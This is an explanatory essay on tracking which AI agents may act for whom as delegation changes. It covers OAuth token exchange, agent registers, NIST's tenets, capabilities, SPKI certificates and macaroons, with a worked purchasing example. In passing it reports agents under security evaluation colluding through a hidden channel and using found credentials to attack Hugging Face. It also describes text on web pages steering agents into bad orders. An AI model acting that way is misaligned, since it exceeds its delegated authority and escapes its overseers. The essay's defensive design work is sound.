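# Knowing Which AI Agents May Act for Whom as Delegation Changes

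## What it means to know whom an agent acts for

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions through software tools, such as querying a database, sending a message or placing an order. An agent usually acts for a person or organisation, called its principal, which gives it some power to act within limits. An agent can also start or instruct another agent, called a sub-agent, which needs some of that power too. After a few such steps, a supplier can receive an order from software that nobody at the buying firm has heard of. The supplier, the firm's auditors and the person whose budget pays for the goods may all want to know who the software was acting for.

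Authority legibility is the degree to which people can find out, correctly and in time, which agents hold which authority and for whom. Companies have long kept track of what each employee may do on their computers. At NIST, the US standards institute, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) took up the same problem for agents in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* and invited public comment. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) set the standard that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a human principal, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments that do all of this reliably from end to end.

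### A purchasing example

Dana, a purchasing manager, lets agent A spend up to 20,000 dollars on supplies. A splits the job by giving sub-agent B read access to price lists and letting sub-agent C order up to 12,000 dollars' worth of goods. Omar, a colleague with a separate budget, lets the same A spend up to 8,000 dollars, and A lets C order up to 3,000 of that. On Wednesday at 10:00 the firm cuts Dana's own limit to 5,000 dollars. On Friday Dana leaves the firm.

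Each of these grants is a delegation, in which a principal or an agent lets another agent use some of its authority, within limits, and the receiving agent keeps its own identity. The limits (which actions, on which resources, for how much, until when) are the delegation's scope. A delegation chain is the ordered list of parties through which authority passed to reach the agent that acts. C is at the end of two chains, Dana–A–C and Omar–A–C.

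Attenuation is the rule that each further delegation may narrow the scope but never widen it. A followed this rule when it reduced the limit from 20,000 to 12,000 for C, and would have broken it by letting C spend 25,000 for Dana. But the rule applies to each delegation separately, so it doesn't limit their total. If A let another sub-agent spend a further 12,000 for Dana, each grant would be within A's limit of 20,000 but together they would come to 24,000, so somebody still has to keep a running total.

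Friday calls for revocation, which means withdrawing a delegation or permission before it expires. Wednesday is odder, because attenuation applies only when a permission is granted, and Dana's limit was high enough when A gave C its 12,000. The sensible reading is that from 10:00 on C may spend at most 5,000 for Dana (leaving aside anything already spent) and still 3,000 for Omar, but software won't enforce this unless it is designed to. An access token is a piece of data that a program presents to a service to show what it may do. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can trade one token for another that suits the next service in line. It treats the trade as a one-time event with no tight link between the old token and the new one. The protocol in general does not pass a later revocation down the line, though an implementation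 may.

An order is also a fair test because it can be a high-impact action, one that is costly, hard to reverse or harmful to others if wrong. Payments, deletions and permission changes are other examples. Enterprise Security Tech, covering government guidance on agents, describes scenarios in which compromised agents with excessive permissions approve payments or change contracts while the audit logs look normal.

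### Three questions

People who ask whom an agent acts for may have any of three questions in mind.

Before accepting an order, the supplier needs to know **who may act for whom now**, and the answer goes out of date. On Wednesday, C may place a 7,000-dollar order for Dana at 9:59 but not at 10:01. After Friday, C may not order anything for Dana, but Omar's 3,000-dollar authorization still stands.

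**Under whose authority did an agent take a past action?** An auditor needs the answer as of the minute the agent acted, and later changes don't alter it, so looking up Dana's limit the following Monday doesn't help. If C orders $2,500 worth of goods on Wednesday at 10:20, the order fits within both Dana's reduced limit and Omar's limit of $3,000. Unless someone recorded the principal when C placed the order, the auditor can't tell from the amount whose authority C used.

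**Did the principal want it?** Suppose C spent the 2,500 dollars on toner for Omar when he had asked for paper. The delegation chain was valid and the purchase was within scope, but Omar still has a grievance. C may have misread the request, or text on a supplier's page may have steered it (security researchers call a version of this the confused deputy). To find out which, an investigator needs a provenance record, which shows the delegation an action was taken under and the instructions that led to it. For this reason, Surapani and colleagues keep separate structures for tracing who passed authority to whom and where the content that prompted an action came from.

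### Permission and authority

Sub-agent B can influence orders that it cannot place itself. It holds one permission, a right to perform one kind of action on one resource, which lets it read price lists. But A chooses suppliers based on what B reports. If B reports a wrong price, because it misread the list or because someone doctored the list, the firm's money can go to a different supplier.

The literature on capabilities distinguishes permission from authority. (A capability is an unforgeable reference that points to a resource and gives its holder the right to use it.) In *Robust Composition*, Miller (2006) uses "permission" for what a program may do to the things it can reach directly, and "authority" for all the effects it can cause, whether directly or through permitted dealings with other programs. In Miller's example, Bob has no permission to write to the file that lists a computer's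 user accounts, but he may talk to Alice, who has that permission and writes whatever he asks. Bob therefore has the authority to write to the file. *Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, had earlier given the same example with reading instead of writing.

Alan Karp gives a more everyday example in Nicol (2026), *Permity*, a mailing-list thread. Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that holds a home page, yet every visitor sees its contents. Someone who checked only permissions would think the file was a safe place for secrets. Karp adds that a program's authority changes when the thing it calls on starts to behave differently, even if its permission stays the same. This matters for agents because if the firm replaces the model behind A with one that acts on B's reports more readily, B's authority grows even though nobody has changed its permissions.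 Nicol, who began the thread, finds "permission" and "authority" nearly synonymous in ordinary English and proposed new terms. Miller replied by comparing the distinction to the one between heat and temperature, which people had to draw before they could make sense of thermodynamics.

Authority is what one would like to know, and it is hard to compute. A list of current permissions is trivial to check but unsafe, Miller argues, because it leaves out indirect access. The authority a program will eventually have (EA) depends on how every program along the way behaves, which makes it intractable. What one can calculate is a larger set that is certain to contain it:

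EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

TA, the bound from topology, is based only on who has access to what, and allows for any program doing anything its connections permit. BA, the bound from behaviour, is tighter because it also takes account of what some of the programs will and won't do. An effect outside either set is also outside EA. In the example, B can send text to A, and A can spend 28,000 dollars for its two principals. On topology alone, B might bring about orders for all 28,000, which is a safe bound but not a very useful one. If A's orders have to pass through an ordinary program that refuses any supplier not on an approved list, B can bring about orders only for what those suppliers sell. A fixed program has to do the checking because, as Surapani and colleagues put it, language models are unreliable subjects for authorization, and a system should treat their output as a proposal to check. Drossopoulou,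 Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, have since proposed formal definitions of permission, authority and their bounds.

The two notions can differ even when everyone behaves well. Suppose A follows good practice and gives C a small forwarding program with an off switch instead of direct access to the ordering system. Miller credits this pattern to Redell, who described it in 1974. It makes revocation easy, because switching the program off stops C's orders. But if a security officer asks for a list of everyone with permission to use the ordering system, as Karger and Herbert proposed in 1984, the list will include the forwarding program but not C, even though C can place orders through it.

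### What the supplier's log shows

Now suppose C signs in to the supplier's site with Dana's username and password. This is impersonation, in which an agent uses its principal's own login or token, so records show only the principal. Jones and colleagues describe an impersonator as "indistinguishable" from the principal within the rights the token covers, whereas a delegate keeps a separate identity and everyone understands that it represents someone else. They don't rule out impersonation, and they note that a token for it can have a narrow scope, a short life or a single use. A shared password has none of these limits, so C can do whatever Dana can do on that site, and the 12,000-dollar ceiling exists only in A's instructions to C.

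People give agents their own personal or work credentials because it is easy. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the institute's identity specialists, reports that this has quickly become common. Ordinary computers already work in a similar way. Miller and Shapiro point out that a game of Solitaire runs with all the authority of the person who opens it and could read that person's email without breaking a rule.

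The supplier's log for the order at 10:20 on Wednesday then contains something like this:

> Wed 10:20 | user: dana | order placed | 2,500 dollars

Services today often log an agent's request just as they would log the user's own, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. The opposite fault also occurs. SC Media gives a sample log entry that names only a generic software account, with no sign of the person the software was working for.

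If C placed the order for Omar, the line above is worse than incomplete. An auditor who reads it will charge the wrong budget and question the wrong person. A fuller entry might run:

> Wed 10:20 | agent C, instructed by agent A | for Omar | Omar to A, up to 8,000 dollars; A to C, up to 3,000 dollars; both in force at 10:20 | order placed | 2,500 dollars | from Omar's request for paper

The chain establishes whose authority C acted under. The words "in force at 10:20" establish that C was entitled to act at that minute, provided that somebody actually checked, and the next order needs its own check. The entry cannot establish whether Omar wanted the goods, but it points to the request, which a person can compare with what arrived.

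If C has been using Dana's login for everything and the firm closes Dana's account on Friday, Omar's orders stop too. If the firm forgets to close it, orders continue in the name of someone who no longer works there. With two separate delegations, the firm can end Dana–A–C and keep Omar–A–C.

### Why agents are harder to follow than ordinary programs

Firms have run software under its own accounts for decades. A payroll program does the same job every month, and its owner can say which records it touches because a programmer specified them in advance.

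An agent chooses its tools and requests as it works toward a goal, so its next action is hard to predict from the application's name. Adding a tool also extends what the agent can do without changing its code. NIST warns that agents with broad instructions may try several routes to a goal, use unexpected tools or data, and even use credentials that someone left exposed. South observes that clicking a button clearly expresses intent, but when a person forwards a long email thread or uploads a scanned invoice with a spoken command, the agent has to work out how much authority the person meant to give.

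Agents also start sub-agents, sometimes thousands of them. In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had roughly 10,000 agents running at once. Many sub-agents are short-lived, so C may be gone by the time an auditor asks about it, even though the goods are in the warehouse. Context is also lost at each step. Surapani and colleagues describe how a lead agent summarises the user's task and passes only part of it to a sub-agent, which then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software and not the user.

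An agent may also serve several people at once, but OAuth, the usual standard for letting software use a person's accounts, assumes one person per grant. South imagines a chief financial officer's agent that answers questions in a shared chat channel and reveals salaries because it is allowed to read whatever the officer can. No popular protocol supports such shared agents. Agent A has a milder version of this problem, since a bulk order for both Dana and Omar belongs to neither chain alone.

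Last, an agent can keep working long after someone makes a request. In another of South's cases, setting up a new employee can take an agent days or weeks, and access tokens tied to a person's login session don't last that long. The agent needs its own identity that remains valid after the person logs off or, like Dana, leaves.

NIST regards many of these problems as ones that have troubled identity systems for decades, and South judges existing standards good enough when an agent works inside one organisation while its user waits for the result. The purchasing example is harder because it has two principals, a sub-agent that places the orders, an outside supplier, and a limit that changes midweek.

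A firm could keep its knowledge of who may act for whom in a register of agents' identities, in the credential each agent presents, in a live graph of the delegations in force, or in the log of what the agents did.

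## The view that every agent needs its own registered identity

Organisations already keep a register of who may act for them, but they built it for people. When Dana joined the firm, an administrator opened an account in the staff directory, added it to the purchasing group and set a spending limit. On Friday an administrator closes the account, which should end Dana's access to every connected system. The most conservative way to handle agents is to give them entries in the same directory.

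In a blog post of 27 August 2026, NIST called for organisations to treat each agent as a first-class entity with its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all tied to the person or system that operates it. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of the consultancy KloudStax, gives a practical version of this rule in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). An agent that does a job for the business, such as sorting support tickets, uses only its own identity. An agent that does a task for one person also sends that person's identity with each request. It may do only what both it and the person are allowed to do, and the logs record both names.

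That rule works well when Dana's limit changes. C may spend the smaller of its own 12,000-dollar ceiling and whatever Dana may spend at the time, so the amount C may spend falls on Wednesday and reaches zero on Friday without anyone having to find and rewrite C's grant. This works only if the ordering system looks up Dana's limit when the order arrives, and many systems issue tokens to avoid such lookups.

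Separate identities also help a firm contain a compromised agent. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a May 2026 NIST workshop with more than 400 participants. They warned that cutting one machine off the network may not stop a compromised agent, because the agent can reach several tools and services. They wanted to contain agents by withdrawing credentials and authorizations. A firm can withdraw C's access without locking Dana out only if C has its own credentials.

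The approach also takes less work than starting over. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, finds specialists divided on whether to evolve today's standards or replace them, with most favoring evolution. South's white paper for the OpenID Foundation, published in October 2025, also builds on existing standards. A subgroup of the foundation is more guarded about what firms have installed. Replying to a separate NIST request, the OpenID Foundation (2026) pointed to a mismatch between the fine-grained control that people and agents expect and an identity layer that is still maturing.

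### How OAuth works

Most of this case rests on OAuth. Suppose a calendar app wants to read someone's appointments. OAuth gives the app a token for that purpose alone, in place of the person's password. With agent A in the place of the app, the usual sequence runs like this:

1. A sends Dana's browser to the firm's authorization server, the program that issues tokens, with a request for particular permissions.
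2. Dana logs in there, reads the request and approves it. A never sees the password.
3. The server sends back a short-lived code, and A swaps the code for an access token.
4. A presents the token to the ordering system, which checks that it is genuine, in date and broad enough for the order.

A companion standard, OpenID Connect, adds an identity token from which the software can learn who logged in.

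An ordinary access token is a bearer token, so anyone who copies it can use it. NIST recommends short lifetimes and protocols that require the sender to prove possession of a secret key, which makes a copied token useless without the key.

### A token with two names

So far Dana has authorised A, but C places the orders. The token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues (its number is RFC 8693) covers this step. C sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents the person it wants to act for, and an actor token, which represents C itself. If C sends only the subject token, delegation is impossible and the new token names Dana alone. If C sends both, the server can issue a composite token, whose contents might look like this:

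```
{
  "iss": "https://login.firm.example",
  "aud": "https://orders.supplier.example",
  "exp": 1796207100,
  "scope": "order:create",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-C" }
}
```

The first two lines identify the issuer and the service that should accept the token. The third is the expiry time, 10:25 on a Wednesday, in seconds since 1970. The "sub" field is the subject, Dana, and "act" is the actor, C.

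This token lets the supplier log both names. It has one subject, so C needs a second token to act for Omar. The token C presents with the 10:20 order identifies the budget to charge, though C can still pick the wrong token.

To record that C got the job from A, the server nests A inside C's entry:

```
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-C",
    "act": { "sub": "agent-A" }
  }
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and earlier actors are nested deeper. This looks like the delegation chain Dana–A–C, and it is much more useful to an auditor than no record. But under the standard, a service deciding whether to allow a request must consider only the token's top-level contents and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only".

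If the supplier hears on Wednesday morning that someone has hijacked A, it can see A's name in the token, but the standard doesn't let it refuse the order for that reason. Each actor's nested entry may also contain only identity details, so it has no place for the 12,000-dollar limit that A set for C or the date that grant ends. An auditor can therefore see who came before C but can't check whether A narrowed the authority it passed on. Even the list of names can be untidy, because the standard doesn't settle whether a server should merge the entries when one agent exchanges tokens twice.

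The rule is defensible because a supplier can hardly be expected to know the firm's internal agents, and the firm's authorization server can check them before it issues a token. The standard supports this with an optional "may_act" field, which identifies who may become the actor for a given subject. So the firm can refuse C a token if it distrusts A. But the supplier then relies on the firm's judgement at the moment of exchange. Later revocations don't automatically apply to the issued token, so that judgement can be out of date by the time the order arrives.

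Plain OAuth scopes such as "order:create" are too coarse to express a limit of 12,000 dollars with one supplier. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, a standard by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, lets software describe the action, amount and recipient in structured fields, which the person approves and the service enforces.

Checking attenuation across such descriptions takes extra work because each service defines its own fields and, as Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge, no standard method exists for comparing two arbitrary requests. In one of their examples, permission to write includes permission to read, but another service could define the words differently. The firm's server therefore needs separate rules for each supplier before it can check whether A has given C more permissions than A had.

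### Binding the person, the agent and the grant

A supplier learns very little about C from an identifier such as "agent-C". *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect with credentials that describe the agent. A service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person granted the permissions the agent is using.

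Their delegation credential combines information that today's systems often keep separate. It contains data identifying the person, which might come from an email account, a company login or a stronger digital identity. It also contains a unique identifier for the agent and properties such as its known limitations. Finally, it lists the permissions being delegated and restricts the contexts in which they apply. Cryptographic signatures make the credential verifiable and link it to the person who delegated. Swapping C's identifier for another agent's, or changing 12,000 to 25,000, would invalidate the signature.

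Including an agent's properties in its credential can be useful for more than assigning blame. South and colleagues imagine a physician who uses a text-only agent in a telemedicine portal. Because the agent logs in with basic credentials, the portal treats it as able to do whatever a physician can and sends it the full record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent cannot process the video, so it produces a diagnosis from the text, with a standard caveat that the physician overlooks. If the credential had declared the limitation, the portal could have requested a human review. The case is hypothetical, and the benefit depends on the portal reading the declaration and responding appropriately.

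Their flight-booking example is closer to Dana's situation. A person could paste a credit card number into an agent's instructions and tell it to keep to a budget, but the budget then holds only as long as the model follows instructions and nobody tricks it. With an authenticated delegation, the booking service stores the card and enforces the limit itself. South and colleagues also suggest separate credentials for separate parts of life, so that a service can refuse when someone's assistant tries to fill in a personal form with information from work documents.

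### What an agent register holds

A token lasts minutes or hours. The register holds the facts that should outlast it. The entry for C might run:

> agent C | owner: purchasing systems team | purpose: place orders for supplies | permitted systems: supplier's ordering site | status: active

ABT Labs publishes a fuller template with fields for an accountable executive, a risk tier, permitted action types and a status, which can be active, suspended or decommissioned. Under its rules, an agent without an entry in the register gets no credentials.

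The owner in this entry is responsible for the agent's upkeep and can switch it off, and is neither of C's principals, Dana and Omar. If the firm records Dana as C's owner, C will have no owner on Friday, even though Omar still needs it. If the register lists only the owner, the firm cannot tell from it whose order C placed at 10:20. The firm has to use the register together with the tokens, and a tidy list of agents can give a false impression that it knows whom they are acting for.

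Someone enrols an agent in the register by giving it an owner, a purpose and an identifier. The firm then issues credentials. A framework called SPIFFE can give a running program a cryptographic identity, so nobody has to paste a password into its settings. Each agent needs its own credential because, as Thakker warns in Help Net Security, agents that share one behind a proxy (a program that attaches the credential to their requests) all look identical in the logs.

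An agent changes after enrolment, and its entry has to change too. The Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity, calls it "identity drift" when an agent's capabilities evolve while its trust and authorization levels stay the same, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. If the firm puts a stronger model behind C, the entry still has the right name and owner, but the risk assessment behind it describes the earlier system. Kantara also warns of orphaned identities that remain after a firm retires an agent, and of dormant credentials that an attacker could pick up.

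Removal therefore means closing the entry and revoking every credential that depends on it, in every connected system. Booth and colleagues are considering a standard called SCIM for this. SCIM lets one system create, update or remove identities in others, but it does not authenticate anyone or grant access. Agents that employees run on their own machines are harder to remove. NIST observes that they make a central register difficult to maintain and encourage people to leave static credentials in local files.

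### From NIST's questions to its ten tenets

NIST's February 2026 concept paper, open for comment until 2 April, shows how much was unsettled at the start of the year. Booth and colleagues asked which facts about an agent are essential to its identity, whether they should stay fixed or change with the task, and whether to tie an identity to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. They also asked how an agent proves its authority for a specific action, how to link its identity to a human's approval, and how to bind a logged action to the person who authorised it.

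NIST received more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Galluzzo told the Authenticate 2026 conference that about 650 came by email, most with dozens of pages of attachments. NIST published a summary and expanded the project to include consumers. The concept paper had limited it to enterprises.

This view is harder to apply to consumers' agents. A firm can require its own agents to enrol, but a shop has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from the customer. NIST's August post describes early work by the FIDO Alliance, the body behind passkeys, on authenticators for agents that could be anchored to a user's identity. The post also warns against relying on human approvals to fill the gaps, because people who see too many requests start approving them without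 thinking.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 27 October 2026) sets out ten tenets. In Biometric Update's summary, every agent should have an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and humans should get involved when the stakes rise. Its permissions should stay separate from its decisions about what to try, and its actions should go into a tamper-evident record that it cannot alter.

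NIST intends the tenets to work together. To protect against a confused deputy, for example, it calls for delegation, least privilege (no more access than the job needs), separation of policy from the agent's decisions, and deterministic access checks. A unique name for C would do nothing by itself to stop text on a supplier's web page from causing C to place a bad order.

NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. The project aims to close this gap by building demonstrations with commercial products and then publishing a practice guide. The NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, invites comments on a rolling basis through its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page. For now the tenets are a specification, and the laboratory work that could show whether a firm can meet all ten at once is still to come.

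### When the chain leaves the firm

The supplier cannot look C up in the firm's directory. Even if the firm gave it access, the supplier would also need access to every other customer's directory, and each customer names agents and defines "active" in its own way. The February concept paper left external agents from untrusted sources out of this first effort, and those are the agents a supplier worries about.

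South and colleagues illustrate the danger with the example of a hospital's agent that submits claims to an insurer's agent. If the two cannot authenticate each other, an impostor can submit false claims in the hospital's name, or the insurer's agent may reject valid claims because it can't confirm who sent them. Encrypting the conversation doesn't help, because encryption alone doesn't verify who is on the other end.

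Identity chaining is the main answer under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth. C asks the firm's authorization server for a signed statement addressed to the supplier's authorization server. The supplier's server verifies the signature, applies its own policy and issues its own token. The supplier needs to trust the firm's server but can ignore the rest of the directory. The firm can also withhold Dana's name, since Jones and colleagues allow a token to represent the user by a pseudonym. A related design, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, carries a login from one organisation's identity provider into another's application. NIST still listed this design as emerging in August.

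Both sides also have to describe the actor the same way. McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications supply the pieces but lack a consistent format for delegated actors across token types and a way to classify actors by kind. McGuinness proposed such a format in April as an individual draft, which any IETF participant may submit. Drafts expire after about six months unless renewed, and that version expired on 1 November.

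A shared format would not resolve a deeper objection. In a comment under NIST's August post, the security company Hushmesh argues that an agent inherits the weaknesses of its operator's administrators, key storage and policy systems. Each organisation in a chain adds its own weaknesses, and the last service has to trust them all. Hushmesh has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a different architecture. Still, a valid signature from a firm's server proves only that the server signed, and a careless firm's server will sign for its agents too.

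### When agents start other agents

A staff directory is designed for new members who arrive slowly enough for someone to enrol them. Kantara's risk group planned to extend its framework for human identities to agents but ended up writing a separate one, Biometric Update reports. Agents can be created without any standard process for issuing credentials, last for seconds or indefinitely, and multiply by copying. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work involved 10,000 agents, which is more than the number of staff at most firms.

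Software can enrol software, so the number of agents is manageable. But if agent A can create agent C's entry in a fraction of a second, the rule that an agent without an entry gets no credentials no longer ensures that a person has checked C. A's owner can still answer for everything A starts, provided that each new entry records the parent agent.

The alternative is to identify the place where an agent runs. Spruce Systems (2026), an identity vendor, compares agents to the sealed containers in which firms already run cloud software in its response to NIST. The container receives an identity along with its storage, computing power and network access, and whatever agent runs inside uses that identity. The IETF's WIMSE group is extending this kind of workload identity across multiple systems. Workload identity suits short-lived agents, since the identity can disappear with the container. But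 it is less precise, because if A and C share a container, the supplier may not be able to tell them apart.

Neither method helps much when agents obtain someone else's credentials. Kantara's John Fiske cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during security evaluations. According to an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation set up a channel between themselves, and around 700 joined the attack. They found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information. A perfect register of all 1,200 agents would have helped the investigators, but it would not have stopped a service from accepting a valid key. The identity camp therefore emphasizes credentials that work only for their proper holder.

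The IETF is developing transaction tokens for chains of honest sub-agents. These tokens carry the user's identity and the context of a request through internal services, and NIST hopes they will help each step narrow the authority it passes on. In August, NIST described both transaction tokens and WIMSE as work in progress, and in October it still reported gaps in the standards as a whole.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most direct repair to the nested token, but also the least settled. It sets out six ways to preserve a delegation path from one exchange to the next. Some disclose every actor to the receiving service, while others disclose only a subset or the current actor. It is also an individual draft, and the June version expires on 17 December 2026. Under the published standard, a supplier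 that receives C's token can see A's name in it but has no agreed way to check how the name got there.

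## The view that proof of authority should travel with each request

The supplier doesn't need to know who C is if C's order comes with proof that somebody entitled to spend the firm's money let C spend it. Similarly, a cinema usher checks tickets without having a list of who bought them. People who favour carried proof want agents like C to present a credential that includes the limits on their authority. The supplier would check the credential by calculation, without consulting the firm's directory.

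Sending proof of authority with each request suits outside suppliers and short-lived sub-agents, which a register handles badly. A can also give C a narrower version of its own authority directly, whereas the token exchange in RFC 8693 requires a request to the authorization server for each new token.

### Capabilities

In the 1960s, designers of shared computers proposed giving each running job a list of capabilities for the things it could use. The more common arrangement is an access control list, in which each file has a list of the users who may open it. In a table with users down the side and files across the top, an access list is a column and a capability list is a row. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that the two look equivalent only because the table leaves out how its entries change.

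An access list has to name its users, which is hard when they are programs that start and stop. With capabilities, one program can start another and give it only the right to place orders, without an administrator creating an account. In 2003, Miller and colleagues knew of no access-list system that treated each running program as a separate user. Workload identities have since narrowed that gap.

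Capabilities also make a program choose which authority it is using. The classic confused deputy was a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file. A user could name that file as the output file, and the compiler would overwrite the bills. The system allowed this because it checked only whether the compiler could write there. C has a similar problem with its two budgets. If C's access depends on its name, the supplier learns only that C may order. Each order draws on a specific budget if C has to present either a capability that came from Dana or one that came from Omar.

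### The logic of acting for someone

When a request arrives from another computer, the service needs rules for working out whose request it is. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, set out such rules as a formal logic and built a system on them. They use "principal" more broadly than it is used here, for anything that can be the source of a statement, including a machine or an encryption key. Their central relation is "speaks for", written ⇒. If X speaks for Y, then anyone who receives a statement from X may treat it as coming from Y:

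(X ⇒ Y) ⊃ ((X says s) ⊃ (Y says s))

A handoff rule lets Y create this relation by declaring it. The relation also chains, so if a key speaks for Dana and Dana speaks for the purchasing department, a message signed with the key counts as the department's.

"Speaks for" is too strong for an agent. If A spoke for Dana, everything A sent would count as Dana's own word, which amounts to impersonation. Lampson and colleagues therefore added a compound principal, "B for A", meaning B acting on A's behalf. In the purchasing example, Dana declares that A, when it quotes Dana, speaks for "A for Dana", and A accepts by making the same declaration. Both must consent because a request from "A for Dana" draws on the authority of both.

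The requirement to quote is useful for an agent with two principals. A must name Dana to use Dana's authority, so it won't use that authority by accident while working for Omar. The expression can also be nested, so that C's orders come from either "C for (A for Dana)" or "C for (A for Omar)", and a service can put only one of them on its access list. In the 1992 system, a file's access list could admit one user's requests only when they came through the accounting program on an approved machine.

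Each delegation in that system lasted about 30 minutes, after which the delegate had to ask for a new one. For jobs that kept running after the user logged out, Lampson and colleagues suggested a highly available "agent" that would renew the credentials, but said they had not worked out the details. The logic also has no ready way to express a limit of 12,000 dollars. A principal can restrict itself by adopting a role. The paper also mentions narrower versions of "speaks for", such as one that covers only requests to read a file, but the version it develops covers every statement.

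### Certificates that give authority to keys

Lampson also co-wrote *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, Frantz and colleagues, 1999), which describes a design that does have a place for the limit. A certificate is a statement signed with a private key, which anyone can check with the matching public key. Most certificates tie a key to a name, but the paper argues that a service almost never bases its decision on how someone's name is spelled. The service has to check whether the holder of a key may do something, so an SPKI certificate grants the authority directly to the key. If investigators later want a name, they can look up who holds the key.

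The paper illustrates the advantage with a firewall that protects US military computers. With an access list, the firewall would have to store the name of everyone allowed through. It would also need rules about who could edit which entries, since the Army shouldn't decide on access for the Navy, and those rules would come to mirror the structure of the whole Defense Department. With SPKI, the firewall stores only the Secretary of Defense's key, so it could be a sealed box small enough to hold in one hand. The Secretary signs certificates for subordinates, who sign certificates for theirs, and a soldier at the end of the line presents the whole chain to the firewall.

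To check a chain, the service reduces each certificate to five fields: who grants, who receives, whether the receiver may delegate further, what the grant allows and when it is valid. It then combines neighbouring certificates:

```
(Dana, A, may delegate,     up to 20,000, until Friday)
(A,    C, may not delegate, up to 12,000, until Thursday)
---------------------------------------------------------
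(Dana, C, may not delegate, up to 12,000, until Thursday)
```

The combination is valid only if the receiver in one line is the grantor in the next and had permission to delegate. The limits and dates in the result are the overlap of the two originals. If A had written 25,000 for C, the overlap would still be 20,000, so A can't widen the scope even by mistake. But the result doesn't name A. Ellison and colleagues allow a service to issue the result as a new certificate, and an auditor who received only that certificate wouldn't learn that A was involved, so the firm has to keep the originals.

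The SPKI group disagreed about whether a grantor should be able to forbid further delegation. Opponents pointed out that a holder who may not delegate can lend out the private key or sign requests on other people's behalf, which is worse. The group settled on a yes-or-no setting. It rejected a limit on the number of steps because nobody can predict how many a task will need, and because such a limit doesn't restrict how many delegates each holder can have. The second reason applies well to agents, since a lead agent can start thousands of sub-agents one step below it.

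SPKI was published as an experimental protocol. Fifteen years later, in *Macaroons*, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) observed that flexible certificate systems like it were little used in cloud services, perhaps because of their cost, their complexity or the coordination they require.

### A macaroon for agent C

A macaroon is a token that serves much the same purpose without signatures. It uses a keyed hash, a function H that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Only someone with the key can compute the code, and nobody can work out the key from the code.

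Suppose the supplier issues Dana a token with the identifier "order-881" and keeps a secret root key, K. The token then passes from Dana to A to C:

```
s0 = H(K,  "order-881")             supplier gives s0 to Dana
s1 = H(s0, "spend up to 20,000")    Dana gives s1 to A
s2 = H(s1, "spend up to 12,000")    A gives s2 to C
```

C receives the identifier, the two limits in plain text and s2, but not s0 or s1. When C places an order, the supplier starts from K, repeats the three calculations and compares the result with s2. If they match, it checks the order against both limits. The supplier does not need to know of A or C in advance, and Dana and A could add their limits without contacting it.

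C can also add a limit by computing H(s2, "paper only") and passing on the result. To remove the 12,000-dollar limit, C would need s1, which it can't recover from s2. If C changes "12,000" to "25,000" in the text, the supplier's calculation gives a different code and the order fails. C may append "spend up to 25,000", but the order still has to satisfy every limit in the list. The token enforces attenuation only if A keeps s1 to itself, since C could use s1 to make a token without the 12,000-dollar limit.

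The method is also fast. On the server that Birgisson and colleagues tested, computing a keyed hash took 2.8 microseconds, while generating a key pair for RSA, a common signature scheme, took 54,000 microseconds. At those speeds, a lead agent that started 10,000 sub-agents would need about 0.03 seconds of processor time to compute a hash for each one, but nine minutes to generate a key pair for each. Newer signature schemes generate keys much faster, so speed is now a weaker reason to avoid signatures.

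Limits such as these are fixed when someone adds them, but on Wednesday the firm cuts Dana's. Macaroons can handle this with a third-party caveat, a condition that somebody other than the supplier has to confirm. Dana's software could add one that requires the firm's budget service to approve each order. It picks a random key, r, and puts two encrypted copies in the token, one that the budget service can open and one for the supplier. C sends the first copy to the budget service, which checks the order against Dana's current limit. If the order passes, the service returns a small macaroon, valid for perhaps a minute, whose chain of hashes starts from r. C presents both macaroons to the supplier, which uses its own copy of r to check the second without contacting the budget service. The service would approve C's 7,000-dollar order at 9:59 but not at 10:01.

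Madden (2024) shows how to use macaroons as OAuth tokens, so that a holder can move a token's expiry date earlier but not later. Madden also lists practical drawbacks: macaroons have no standard, and few people like the library that serves as a substitute for one.

### What the macaroon leaves out

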